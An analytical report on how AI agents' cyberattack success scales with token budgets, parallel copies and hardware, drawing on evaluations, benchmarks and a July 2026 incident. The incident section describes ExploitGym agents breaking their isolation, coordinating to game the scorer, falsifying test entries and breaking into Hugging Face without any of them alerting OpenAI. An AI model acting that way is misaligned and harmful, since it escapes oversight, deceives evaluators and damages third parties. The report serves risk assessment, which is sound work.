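A task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times the tokens if b is 1, and about five times as many if b is 0.7. A fixed budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first, and an agent may fail one of them only because it needed more tokens. AISI cautions that individual tasks vary a lot around this trend and that human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty.

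The exponent is hard to reconcile with AISI's rough scale, in which an hour's work takes millions of tokens and a week's work takes billions. That is a thousandfold increase, but a working week is about 40 hours, so even with b at 1 it should take about 40 times as many tokens as an hour's work. The simulated corporate network fits the exponent better. It takes an expert about 20 hours and needed at least 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour of expert time, which would put a week's work at about 60 million. This is only one task, but whether a week's work takes 60 million tokens or several billion makes a large difference to what a month of running time could achieve.

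### Where extra tokens did little

McFadyen and colleagues ran the same kind of test on benchmarks from other fields. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that a second model grades against doctors' criteria, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million increased the average score by 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, going from 16 million tokens to 30 million also added only 0.3 points. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak. HealthBench fits this explanation well, while SWE-Bench Pro fits it less well, though its usual budget was already large.

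Even on HealthBench, extra compute helped when the researchers split it across several attempts. Ten attempts, each with a tenth of the tokens, produced at least one successful answer 78% of the time, compared with 50% for one long attempt. This is only useful if somebody can tell which of the ten answers is right. Patients usually can't, but attackers often can by testing whether an exploit works.

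The gains from dividing the budget were smaller on benchmarks where the agent works in a persistent environment, as a hacking agent does. On two software benchmarks and one mathematics benchmark, ten shorter attempts beat one long attempt by three to six points, but only with large total budgets, between about 5 million and 30 million tokens. The newest models gained least, and some did worse with ten attempts than with one. McFadyen and colleagues didn't make this comparison on the cyber tasks, so their results don't show how an attacker should split a given number of tokens.

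*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) adds evidence from four general benchmarks with budgets between 100,000 and 100 million tokens, comparing solutions by Elo rating, the system that ranks chess players. The best of ten independent attempts beats a single attempt ten times out of eleven, a lead of 400 Elo points, so independent attempts gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. Agents that continued a single attempt kept improving throughout, but at the largest budgets, with all tasks pooled, every agent gained less than 400 points per tenfold increase. At those budgets, a user who can recognise the best answer does better by starting new attempts than by extending an old one.

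### A rating is one point on a curve

If success depends on the budget, a test score shows only how well a model does at the budget the evaluators chose. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a security model, argues that a score without a stated budget measures the budget as much as the model. Its own tests allow one attempt of at most five steps, which makes comparisons fair but keeps scores far below what the same models could reach.

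The budget can change which model performs best. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find a flaw in real open-source software, prove it by crashing the program, and repair it. The benchmark has 920 known flaws from 139 projects, and the researchers varied the budget on the first 615. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed at each per-task spending limit, with a time limit of 90 minutes.

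| Model | $1 limit | $2 limit | $5 limit | $10 limit | No cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4% | 2.0% | 11.0% | 19.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0% | 5.5% | 10.4% | 10.6% | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 4.4% | 8.1% | 14.5% | 20.7% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.7% | 11.9% | 17.4% | 22.6% | – |

With a $1 limit, Opus 4.5 scored lowest of the four models. Only Opus was also run without a cost limit, and it then had the highest score in the table. Opus costs more per token, so a dollar limit stops it after fewer tokens, and more than half of its runs hit the $10 limit.

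These results conflict with AISI's much less than Shi and colleagues' phrase "diminishing returns" suggests. Returns per dollar did diminish, since Gemini 3 Pro gained about seven points from its second dollar and only five from its last five dollars, but AISI's logarithmic rule also implies diminishing returns per dollar. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex gained more when the budget doubled from $5 to $10 than when it doubled from $1 to $2. With no cost limit, Opus 4.5 also gained more from its third half-hour than from its second. Only Sonnet 4.5 clearly stopped improving. On the full set of 920 tasks, the newer Opus 4.6 went from 37.9% to 62.6% when the researchers removed the $10 limit.

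Capability mattered just as much as budget in the same tests. GPT-5.4 completed 65.9% of the 920 tasks within the $10 limit, slightly more than Opus 4.6 completed with no limit. Shi and colleagues also found that when an agent retried a failed task without guidance, it nearly always failed again because it tended to repeat its mistakes. Giving Opus 4.5 a summary of its first attempt and the reason it had failed raised its overall success rate from 34.1% to 41.2%. The failed retries are more evidence that the formula for independent attempts overstates what simple repetition achieves.

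In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), ten models attempted ten security challenges three times each, using between 8.8 million and 58.1 million tokens per run on average. Models that used more tokens didn't reliably do better, and the best model, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, used fewer than several weaker ones. This shows that a weak model can't be expected to beat a strong one merely by using more tokens. But each model used as many tokens as it happened to need or waste, so the comparison mixes the effect of tokens with differences in skill and doesn't show whether any model would do better with a larger budget.

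Policymakers will find it hard to set a risk level by threshold, because a model can be below the threshold at one token budget and above it at another. McFadyen and colleagues argue for reporting the whole curve, because the low end indicates what people with little money could do and the high end what well-funded groups could do. A regulator who wanted a single number would have to decide which of these groups to base it on.

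### A simulated network at 100 million tokens

The experiments with the largest budgets for a whole attack used AISI's simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens each. Mythos Preview finished 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, finished 16. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to get further with more. It failed on AISI's other network, a simulated industrial system, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections before it reached the industrial equipment.

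Results improved within weeks, without a new model release. An updated version of Mythos Preview completed the corporate network in six of ten attempts and the industrial system in three of ten. According to later results collected by Crosley, four publicly available commercial models had completed the corporate network by late July, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had completed it in one of ten. AISI gave all these models the same network and a similar budget, so most of the rise between April and July came from better models.

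Strong models no longer all keep improving as their token budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues found that the later version of Mythos Preview levelled off before 100 million tokens, at a high average number of steps but short of all 32. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low number, while the other three models in their comparison were still improving. Crosley reports that the open-weight GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* relied on AISI's April observation that models showed no sign of diminishing returns, but for the strongest model in that test, this held for only one version. Attempts that hadn't succeeded by the time a model levelled off were probably stuck, in which case a fresh start would help more than extra tokens.

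AISI gave no cost for the April test. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* estimated $12,500 per attempt by pricing the whole budget as output tokens, the most expensive kind. Crosley cites prices that AISI published in July for runs of 100 million tokens on its networks: about $85 for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of these models completed the corporate network. Mythos Preview's list price per token is five times that of Opus, so an attempt probably cost about $425, around a thirtieth of the $12,500 estimate.

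On that estimate, the ten attempts in April cost about $4,250 and produced three successes, or roughly $1,400 per success. The later version would cost about $700 per success. The figure may have fallen further, because Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 costs 40% as much per token as Mythos Preview. These estimates use list prices, and AISI has not published the price of a completed attempt, but they suggest that money is a weak barrier to this kind of attack on this kind of network.

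### What a success costs

Cost per success falls and then rises as the token budget grows. With a very small budget, almost every attempt fails, so the cost per success is high. When the budget is very large, most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on their difficult challenges and recommend looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success.

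*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) has data showing the rising part. It tested agents on Cybench, a public set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges, with a limit of $2.10 per attempt, then calculated what each attempt would have achieved if stopped at $0.80. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76% of challenges by $0.80 and 86% by $2.10. The higher limit raised its total cost by 61% and its successes by 13%, so each additional success cost four to five times as much as the average earlier one.

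The published cost per success is probably too high. The $1.16 given for GPT-5.5 seems to come from dividing the cost of three rounds of attempts by the number of challenges solved in one round. The clearest sign is that Claude Opus 4.8's total of $94.58 is more than 39 attempts at $2.10 each could cost. With the division corrected, GPT-5.5 would cost about $0.39 per success. The mistake wouldn't affect the comparison between the two budgets.

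Given the shape of this curve, an attacker with many tokens who doesn't care which targets fall should stop each attempt near the point where a success takes the fewest tokens on average, then move on to the next target. An attacker who wants one particular organisation has to continue into the part of the curve where success takes many more tokens. This is another reason to expect scale to add more to the number of victims than to the depth of any one intrusion.

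### Attack and defence tasks

Kassianik and colleagues also asked whether defenders gain as much from extra spending as attackers. In their defensive test, an agent searches activity logs to answer 31 questions about two recorded security incidents. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, with an uncertainty range from a 4.9-point loss to a 6.9-point gain. They conclude that offensive performance improves with spending, while defensive investigation depends more on choosing the right searches. An agent that has missed the important clue tends to spend the extra money on searches that don't help.

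The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for a general difference. GPT-5.5 gained more from a larger budget on the defensive test (6.9 points) than on the offensive one (2.6). Opus 4.8 gained little on the defensive test partly because it already scored 91% at $0.80. The questions are also old and public. Without access to the logs, Opus 4.8 still earned 50% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 55%, which suggests the models had seen some of the answers in training.

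Investigating an intrusion is also only one of a defender's jobs. Defenders also find and repair flaws, as the agent must in *CyberGym-E2E*, where larger budgets helped a great deal. Attackers and defenders search for flaws in the same way, and that search is the hardest part of the tasks. Opus 4.5 completed 82% of the repairs when the researchers told it where the program crashed, but only 19% of the full tasks. If extra tokens do favour attackers, they are more likely to do so after a break-in than in the search for flaws beforehand.

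### Offline search and live networks

Whether a larger token budget improves results may depend on where the work takes place. Sean Heelan makes this argument in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026), based on his own experiment. He gave agents running on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code, and asked them to write working exploits under six sets of conditions. He ran each agent ten times with a limit of 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 per run with Opus 4.5.

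The agents produced more than 40 different exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded under all six sets of conditions and Opus 4.5 under all but two. They solved most of the challenges in less than an hour. GPT-5.2 used 50 million tokens on the hardest one, which took a little over three hours and cost about $50. Heelan was running four agents in parallel on it, so he puts the true cost closer to $150. As he made the challenges harder, he could keep finding solutions by spending more, and his budget ran out before he reached the limit of the models' ability.

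Heelan concludes that a group's ability to hack will soon be limited by the number of tokens it can use over time, and no longer by the number of hackers it employs. For this to hold, an agent must be able to search for a solution without human help and check quickly and accurately whether it has found one. Writing exploits meets both conditions. He notes that QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the equivalent parts of Chrome or Firefox, so his results don't prove that the same approach works on those.

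Heelan's third consideration is whether the agent can search offline, on its own copy of the software. There it can fail thousands of times, using up only tokens, and try a solution on a real target only after it works. Much of a real intrusion doesn't allow this, because an agent moving through somebody else's network, keeping its access or taking data out has to search in the live environment, where one wrong action may alert the defender and end the operation. Heelan says his experiment provides less information about these tasks, because they don't depend mainly on using more tokens to search more widely.

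The main reason for caution about AISI's results on simulated networks is that nobody defends those networks. An agent faces no consequences for actions that would otherwise set off an alarm, and it can make the same mistake fifty times. On a defended network, a longer attempt gives the defender more chances to notice it. If every 10 million tokens of activity carried a 10% chance of detection, an agent would have only a 35% chance of reaching 100 million tokens unnoticed, and the later part of AISI's curve would matter much less.

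Nobody has published how an agent's success changes with its token budget when a defender is present. The closest result is a single exercise that Crosley describes, in which AISI had a model attack a test copy of AISI's own research platform, with the same detection systems as the real one. The model found a five-step attack path for less than £150 in tokens. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the model's activity, while a more advanced monitor identified some of it as unusual. AISI says it is building simulated networks with monitoring and real-time response, which would allow a direct test of whether extra tokens still help.

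Budget tests also usually leave out safeguards. In the tests by Kassianik and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 offensive attempts and solved 9% of the challenges. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, the model solved 87%. Other things may have changed between the two runs, but no realistic token budget would have made up for that many refusals. The developer's decision about access can matter more than scale or capability for users of commercial models, but it matters very little for users of open-weight models, who can remove the safeguards.

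Heelan argues that if companies start selling agents that can replace the engineers who keep large companies' systems running, this would be indirect evidence that the same models can probably do much of an intruder's work inside a network. Like intruders, these engineers work in live environments where some mistakes are irreversible, such as deleting the main database. In January he knew of no company that had fully automated the engineers' job. He also asks AI developers to run their agents against real, well-defended software such as the Linux kernel and Firefox, and to publish how many billions of tokens they used and how many working exploits they got. He would consider a result of zero exploits useful if the number of tokens was very large.

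## What happens when many agents work at once

In the budget experiments, a single agent usually got further with more tokens. A second copy of the agent may add less, because it may fail wherever the first did. But copies that can exchange results may divide up a job and do things none could do alone. Researchers have tested both possibilities in small controlled trials, and an OpenAI evaluation that went wrong in July 2026 became an accidental test with far more agents.

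### Repeated tries by copies of one model

Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Zero*, gave small versions of Qwen3, an open-weight model, up to five tries at each of several hundred capture-the-flag challenges. On 192 university-level challenges, a version they had trained on security exercises solved 7.7% in one try and 9.6% in two. If every try had a 7.7% chance on every challenge, two tries would have solved 14.8%. The second try therefore added about a quarter of the gain expected under that assumption, and gains shrank further as the number of tries approached five. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that the first few tries cover most of the useful lines of reasoning. The untrained version solved 2.0% in one try and 3.0% in two, so training raised the solve rate far more than a second try did.

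Newer models show a similar shortfall. *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared five ways of organising agents on 20 small programs, each with one planted flaw. The study tested every combination with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2, both with and without access to the source code, for a total of 600 runs. A run succeeded only if a separate checking program confirmed that the agents had found the flaw and could exploit it.

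| Arrangement | Runs that confirmed the flaw | Cost per confirmed flaw | Median time to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.8% | $0.058 | 53 seconds |
| Three separate agents, best result kept | 64.2% | $0.143 | 112 seconds |
| Three agents that vote on what to try | 45.8% | $0.212 | 98 seconds |
| A planner that picks one flaw for others to test | 36.7% | $0.115 | 111 seconds |
| A planner plus a second line of attack | 51.7% | $0.155 | 169 seconds |

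Three separate agents succeeded 64% of the time, compared with the 88% expected from three independent tries with a 50.8% chance each. They also cost about three times as much as one agent, so each additional confirmed flaw cost about $0.47, eight times the single agent's average. Part of the shortfall comes from four programs in which no arrangement of any model confirmed the flaw in 120 runs. When given the source code, agents usually named the right type of flaw in these programs but could not prove it, and running more copies did not help.

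Extra agents helped most where a single agent did poorly. Using three agents raised the success rate from 33% to 53% when they lacked the source code, as outside attackers usually do, and from 68% to 75% when they had it. The programs were only 15 to 44 lines long, so these figures are weak evidence about large systems.

The gain from adding separate copies also shrank quickly in a trial with many more of them. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran about 100 copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, on each of 12 tasks, including one to exploit a web browser. Each copy worked for 12 hours and could have a program score its work along the way. Depending on the task, 20 copies produced 60% to 94% of the improvement that 100 copies produced, and 50 copies produced 81% to 100%.

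Wang and colleagues explain this with a formula for the best score among N separate attempts:

expected best score = μ + σ × a(N)

Here μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation (how much scores vary between attempts), and a(N) grows slowly with N, from 0 for one attempt to about 1.5 for ten, 2.5 for a hundred and 3.2 for a thousand. On the browser task, a single agent averaged 3.75 on a scale from 0 to 16, with a standard deviation of 0.75. The formula gives about 5.6 for the best of 100 copies and 6.2 for the best of 1,000, so the last 900 agents would add about half a point. The formula assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, which fitted the browser results well up to 100 copies. An unusual approach that only one agent in a thousand tries could still score higher than the formula predicts.

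*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test at OpenAI in which an automated attacker with a fixed number of queries succeeded more often against an AI model when it used them one after another, learning from each, than when it used them on independent tries.

### Agents that share their work

Wang and colleagues also put the same agents into teams of ten. Members could read each other's notes at any time but had no manager or assigned roles. On the browser task, one team averaged 5.4 points, while the formula gives 4.9 for the best of ten separate agents. Both use ten agents for 12 hours, so the difference must come from what the members shared.

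The best way to use 100 agents was usually to run ten such teams separately and keep the best result. This beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. Scores were 27% higher on average across all 12 and 17% higher on the browser task. The advantage was largest where separate agents rarely made progress. On a task that required writing a computer-checked mathematical proof, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19 out of 100 and the best of ten teams scored 55.

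Performance did not keep improving with team size. On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tested it, a single team of 100 did worse than a team of 64, and 8% to 30% worse than ten teams of ten. On two of those tasks it also did worse than the best of 100 agents that shared nothing. In the formula, grouping 100 separate agents into ten teams reduces N from 100 to ten, which lowers the expected best result by about one standard deviation, but the average rises by more than that. A single team of 100 is one attempt, so a(N) is zero and its expected result is just the average. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that large groups, of people as well as models, tend to settle on one solution and stop exploring. They also found that teams of ten did worse when one agent assigned the work.

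In this trial, greater numbers sometimes made up for a weaker model. A team of ten small-model agents cost about as much as one or two agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, and for the same money the small-model teams beat separate GPT-5.6 Sol agents on four of eight tasks. But the method needs a program that scores every attempt, so it suits the offline search that Heelan described better than work inside somebody else's network. By the formula, even the best arrangement of 100 agents would reach only about 6.8 of 16 on the browser task. Modal Labs, one of the institutions behind the paper, rents out computing power, so it benefits when people run more agents.

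David and Gervais found no such benefit from teamwork. Agents that voted did worse than a single agent, and agents led by a planner did worst of all, probably because the agents barely cooperated. The group with a planner tested only the planner's first choice, so a wrong guess at the start ended the run, and the voting agents could only compare their top guesses. The runs were also very short, typically a minute or two, which left little time for one agent to use another's discovery. The study is better evidence about the effects of committing early to one idea than about cooperation.

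Agents that work together use some of their tokens to read and write messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared teams with single agents on general tasks outside security. Teams took between 58% and 515% more turns than a single agent, depending on how they were organised, and the most complicated arrangement took the most, at 44. Every arrangement had the same total number of tokens, about 4,800 per task, so coordination left fewer for the work. AISI's cyber tests use tens of millions of tokens, so the same messages might take up a much smaller share there.

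Whether a team of agents is worth the extra compute depends on the task. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a team with a single agent on 134 simulated household tasks and found that the team did no better when both made the same number of model calls. Even with two to three times as much compute, the team only matched the single agent, and both scored 73.9%. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), however, a team and a single agent each spent $300 speeding up a program on an AMD chip. The team made it 2.13 times as fast, and the single agent 1.65 times.

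A second test in the same paper is more informative about speed. A team and a single agent each had up to 20 hours to work on another piece of software. The single agent took all 20 hours to spend $200, while the team spent that much in eight hours with a similar result. The team kept working until it had spent $509, and finished ahead on every measure. Its advantage came mostly from fitting more work into the deadline. An attacker racing a defender's response could gain in the same way.

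Defenders can use agents as well. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack simulated networks, some built for military training, and then repeated the attacks with AI agents defending. They had tried a single attacker, a group working separately and a team that communicated. They chose the team for the most realistic networks because it could coordinate across different parts of a network, but they based this choice on early sessions, not on a designed comparison.

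In one military scenario, the attackers took over all 16 machines when nobody was defending and none when Claude Opus 4.6 was. In a company scenario, Opus cut the number of captured machines by 45% and slowed the attack to a third of its speed. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues replaced Opus with a smaller model in the company scenario, the attackers captured 11 of 13 machines, the same as with no defender, even though the smaller model noticed them ten times sooner, so the quality of the defending model decided the outcome there. The defenders had unusually good conditions, including full control of every machine in some set-ups, and the security company behind the study, Alias Robotics, was evaluating one of its own models.

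### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to use a given flaw to break into a given program. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to contact one another, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main public account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged in the days up to 13 July.

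The test gave the agents a reason to cooperate. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit through the intended flaw, and the agents that sought contact mostly had impossible tasks. Trying such a task again independently would not help. The agents needed another way to pass, and a method that worked for any task would help all of them.

Wijk and colleagues reconstructed the sequence, with approximate times in UTC:

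- 7 July: OpenAI restarted its ExploitGym runs after a pause, and the first of the agents in the investigators' data began work.
- 8 July, 23:00: One agent opened the channel that most of the others later used. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.
- 9 July, morning: That agent handed its notes to another agent, which had the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The second agent began assigning work to others.
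- 10 July, 09:40: An agent found working Hugging Face credentials.
- 11 July, 04:40: The same agent gained access to data on Hugging Face's servers. Around noon hundreds of agents switched to the attack, and at about 16:00 one of them began running its own code there.
- 12 July, 01:30: A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators think that some outside process ended their runs.
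- 13 July: Hugging Face shut out the agents that were left.

By the early morning of 12 July the agents had reached much more of Hugging Face's infrastructure and copied private database records and code. When the attack began, 533 agents had been in contact for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined it. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal OpenAI research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests, as it does for tests of this kind, and the investigators think those filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions.

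#### Division of labour and wasted work

The agents organised themselves to a considerable degree. The agent with the large budget sent hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of all those exchanged while it was active. Other agents passed on parts of their assignments. The investigators traced 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. In the attack itself, agents specialised in different parts of the job, and new coordinators took over. The group also developed rules for who could change shared resources and how others could object.

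Most of the communication was less formal than this suggests. The investigators sorted the messages automatically and found that, excluding files, about half shared information or ideas, more than a quarter asked questions or made requests, and only about 5% dealt directly with coordination. As in the small teams that Wang and colleagues tested, the main benefit of contact may have been that agents shared discoveries, which here reached hundreds of other agents within hours.

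The agents also wasted a lot of work. The main coordinator noted in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts", and agents overwrote each other's work. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step, then went ahead when none replied. Several set off false alarms with their own tests and had to send corrections, and some broke their own runs during experiments. Wijk and colleagues describe these failures but don't estimate how much of the total work the agents wasted. OpenAI also had them withhold the sizes of the agents' budgets, so outsiders can't compare the resources the attack used with what it achieved.

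The agents' most serious mistake was a shared belief that OpenAI would check how they had got their answers. Within hours of making contact, they had found a way to produce a passing answer for any task. Most held back from relying on it because the published description of ExploitGym led them to expect this second check. OpenAI wasn't running it, so according to Wijk and colleagues the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. Instead, the group spent most of its activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack on ways around the check, and broke into Hugging Face largely to look for clues about it. More than a thousand agents did not correct the error, probably in part because they ran on nearly the same model, read the same paper and then read each other's conclusions.

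The copies also did little to restrain one another. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, which draws on both the outside investigation and OpenAI's own report, only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered telling OpenAI what was going on, and none did. Agents sometimes stopped each other from taking particular steps, but this case gives developers little reason to hope that one copy in a thousand will raise the alarm.

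#### Whether the group did what no single agent could

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, though in the detailed part of the report they write only that even very long-running agents of similar ability "likely" could not have done so. They add in a footnote that, without further experiments, it is hard to know how difficult the milestones were or how much coordination helped or distracted the agents. The agents never achieved their main goal of finding a general way to fool the scorer.

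Their claim is strongest for experiments that end the run of the agent performing them. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it can never see what the scorer does next. Some agents near the end of their budgets arranged for information about the scoring to reach the others after their own runs had ended. Others risked failing their own tasks to test an idea for the group. A single agent cannot use the result of an experiment that ends its own run, however many tokens it has. Many agents that can communicate can therefore learn things that one agent running for longer cannot, though there may be few similar situations outside tests with a scorer.

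The claim is weaker for the break-in itself. One agent found the credentials and, 19 hours later, the first way in. A different agent got its own code running on the servers about 11 hours after that. A few agents might have done the same given enough time, with the other several hundred mainly making the attack faster and broader. Or these two may have succeeded only because hundreds of others had already explored and reported the dead ends. Nobody ran the same tasks with the agents properly isolated, or with ten in contact instead of 1,200, so the incident does not show which explanation is right.

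The evidence has other limits. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI chose the period they could examine and supplied the data. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They estimate that their roughly 1,300 transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the activity on the main channel. About 7% of the transcripts contain entries that agents had falsified in small tests.

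The material was far too long for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its work and expect more. They also warn that its summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, and the comparison with a single agent depends on that assessment. The counts of agents and messages are much more reliable than the judgements about what cooperation achieved.

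### A hundred agents against one person's accounts

The Hugging Face attack used an unreleased model and OpenAI's computing power. *I Asked 100 Agents to Hack Me* (Shankar, 2026) describes what one person could do with open-weight models over a weekend in September. Shankar ran about 100 agents for five hours on three models whose safeguards had been removed, and told them to get into any of his online accounts. The agents had little information beyond his name.

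The agents got into five accounts, or one for every 100 agent-hours. They reached three of the five through old projects he had built himself. They failed to get into the accounts he cared most about, his email, password manager and bank. They also found no previously unknown flaws in other companies' software. Of the six software flaws they claimed to have found, three were unconvincing or had no real effect, so he had to sort real successes from false ones.

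If all 100 agents had independently tried and failed to break into his email account, that would rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 3% per attempt. But the agents chose their own targets, so far fewer may have tried. This is also Shankar's own account of one test on one person, which nobody else has checked. He kept the instructions simple to imitate an unskilled attacker, and thinks better instructions and organised teams could improve the results substantially. The agents worked separately, so he did not test the effect of communication between them.

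### Shown effects and inferred ones

In the controlled trials, running more copies of an agent raised the chance of success against a single target, though by much less than if the attempts were independent. Small teams of agents that share their work can beat the same number of separate agents when a program scores every attempt, but the security evidence for this comes from one task and one small model.

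The other effects are inferred. Shankar's test fits the idea that adding agents mostly helps find more weak targets, but he did not repeat it with ten agents or a thousand. A software test outside security directly supports the gain in speed, and the rapid spread of the Hugging Face attack after the first access is consistent with it. That attack is the only case here in which hundreds of agents got deep into a real company's systems. It combined a strong model, long running times, switched-off filters and contact between agents, so it is impossible to say how much of that depth came from the number of agents.

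## How many agents a given amount of compute can run

Shankar ran about 100 agents, while OpenAI launched tens of thousands for ExploitGym. Hardware sets most of that difference, and a short calculation shows how many agents a given amount of it can run:

copies = chips × tokens each chip writes per second × share of time in use ÷ tokens each agent writes per second

### From chips to copies

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, has published figures for most of these terms. Its *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens per second the world's newest Nvidia chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model. Epoch AI modelled the arithmetic and data movement inside a rack of 72 chips, then adjusted the result to fit 111 speed tests of a nearly identical model. If an agent reads 25,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes, which is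 typical of coding agents, 48,000 racks could generate about 6 billion tokens per second, or 125,000 per rack.

Commercial providers leave chips idle for peaks in demand, and 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a blog post, assumes they use half their capacity. Epoch AI assumes that each user wants at least 35 tokens per second, roughly what providers deliver. On these assumptions, a rack that can generate 125,000 tokens per second can run about 1,800 agents at once (125,000 × 0.5 ÷ 35).

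The number of attempts a given amount of compute can run depends on how long each attempt is. In AISI's tests, an attempt could use up to 50 million tokens, counting both those read and those written. If an agent reads 25,000 tokens and writes 1,000 at each step, that is about 1,900 steps and 15 hours of continuous writing. The table applies this attempt length to three sizes of hardware, then repeats the calculation for agents that read 128,000 tokens at each step.

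| Hardware | Copies at once, 25,000 tokens read per step | Attempts per month | Copies at once, 128,000 tokens read per step | Attempts per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One server with 8 chips | 200 | 9,300 | 17 | 3,900 |
| A cluster of 14 racks (1,008 chips) | 25,000 | 1.2 million | 2,100 | 490,000 |
| A large data centre (280,000 chips) | 7 million | 330 million | 580,000 | 140 million |

The data centre in the last row has the same computing power as Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, the largest in Epoch AI's list of key figures. Epoch AI puts that power at about 700,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. About 280,000 of the newer chips would have the same raw arithmetic speed. The server row is probably optimistic, because Epoch AI's speeds assume 72 closely connected chips.

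Reading more at each step cuts the number of copies twelvefold but the number of attempts by less than 60%, because each agent reaches its 50 million tokens in fewer steps. Agents also wait for commands to finish. If they write only a third of the time, the same hardware can keep about three times as many running, but it completes no more attempts.

Running many copies of a model together takes less computing per copy, partly because they share the work of loading the model. The chips have to load it for each token, which means about 500 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6, but one load can serve everyone using the rack at that moment. In Epoch AI's idealised model, before the adjustment for real speeds, a rack writes about 1,150 tokens per second with one user and nearly 670,000 with about 870 users, or 580 times as much. Such a rack can therefore produce far more tokens by running many copies at ordinary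 speed than by running one copy very fast.

Prices suggest that the table's agent counts are too high. Epoch AI calculates that $300 buys 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6, including the input processed along with them, or $12 per million output tokens. At that price and the estimated token output, a rack in use half the time would earn about $1.9 million a month. New Carlisle cost about $50,000 per H100 equivalent, or roughly $9 million per rack, so a rack would pay for itself in under five months. That conflicts with Epoch AI's guess that the model's developer charges close to cost. Either the guess is wrong or real racks produce far fewer tokens than estimated, in which case the counts could be several times too high.

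### Why rereading is cheap

An agent needs the whole record of its work at every step, including its earlier commands and their outputs. The first time a model reads a piece of text, it does a long calculation on every token and saves the results in memory. At the next step it can load those results instead of repeating the calculation. The saved results for 8,000 tokens take up about 280 megabytes, according to Epoch AI's figures. Storing and moving them still uses resources, but much less than recalculating them would. Writing uses the most resources per token because the model produces tokens one after another, and each one requires another pass through the model and the saved results.

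Claude Opus 4.7's list prices follow the same order, at $25 per million tokens written, $5 per million read for the first time and $0.50 per million reread from storage. An attempt that uses 50 million tokens, with 25 read for each one written and 80% of the reading from storage, costs about $115. With 128 tokens read for each one written and 98% of the reading from storage, the same 50 million tokens cost about $39.

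Token totals from different studies are comparable only if they count the same kinds of token. The 01.me post's figure of 57.6 million tokens a month for an AI worker counts only output. With 25 tokens read for each one written, that worker would use about 1.5 billion tokens a month, enough for 30 AISI attempts rather than one. Google's reported 1.2 billion tokens per second very likely include input, and Epoch AI estimates that only about 130 million of them are output.

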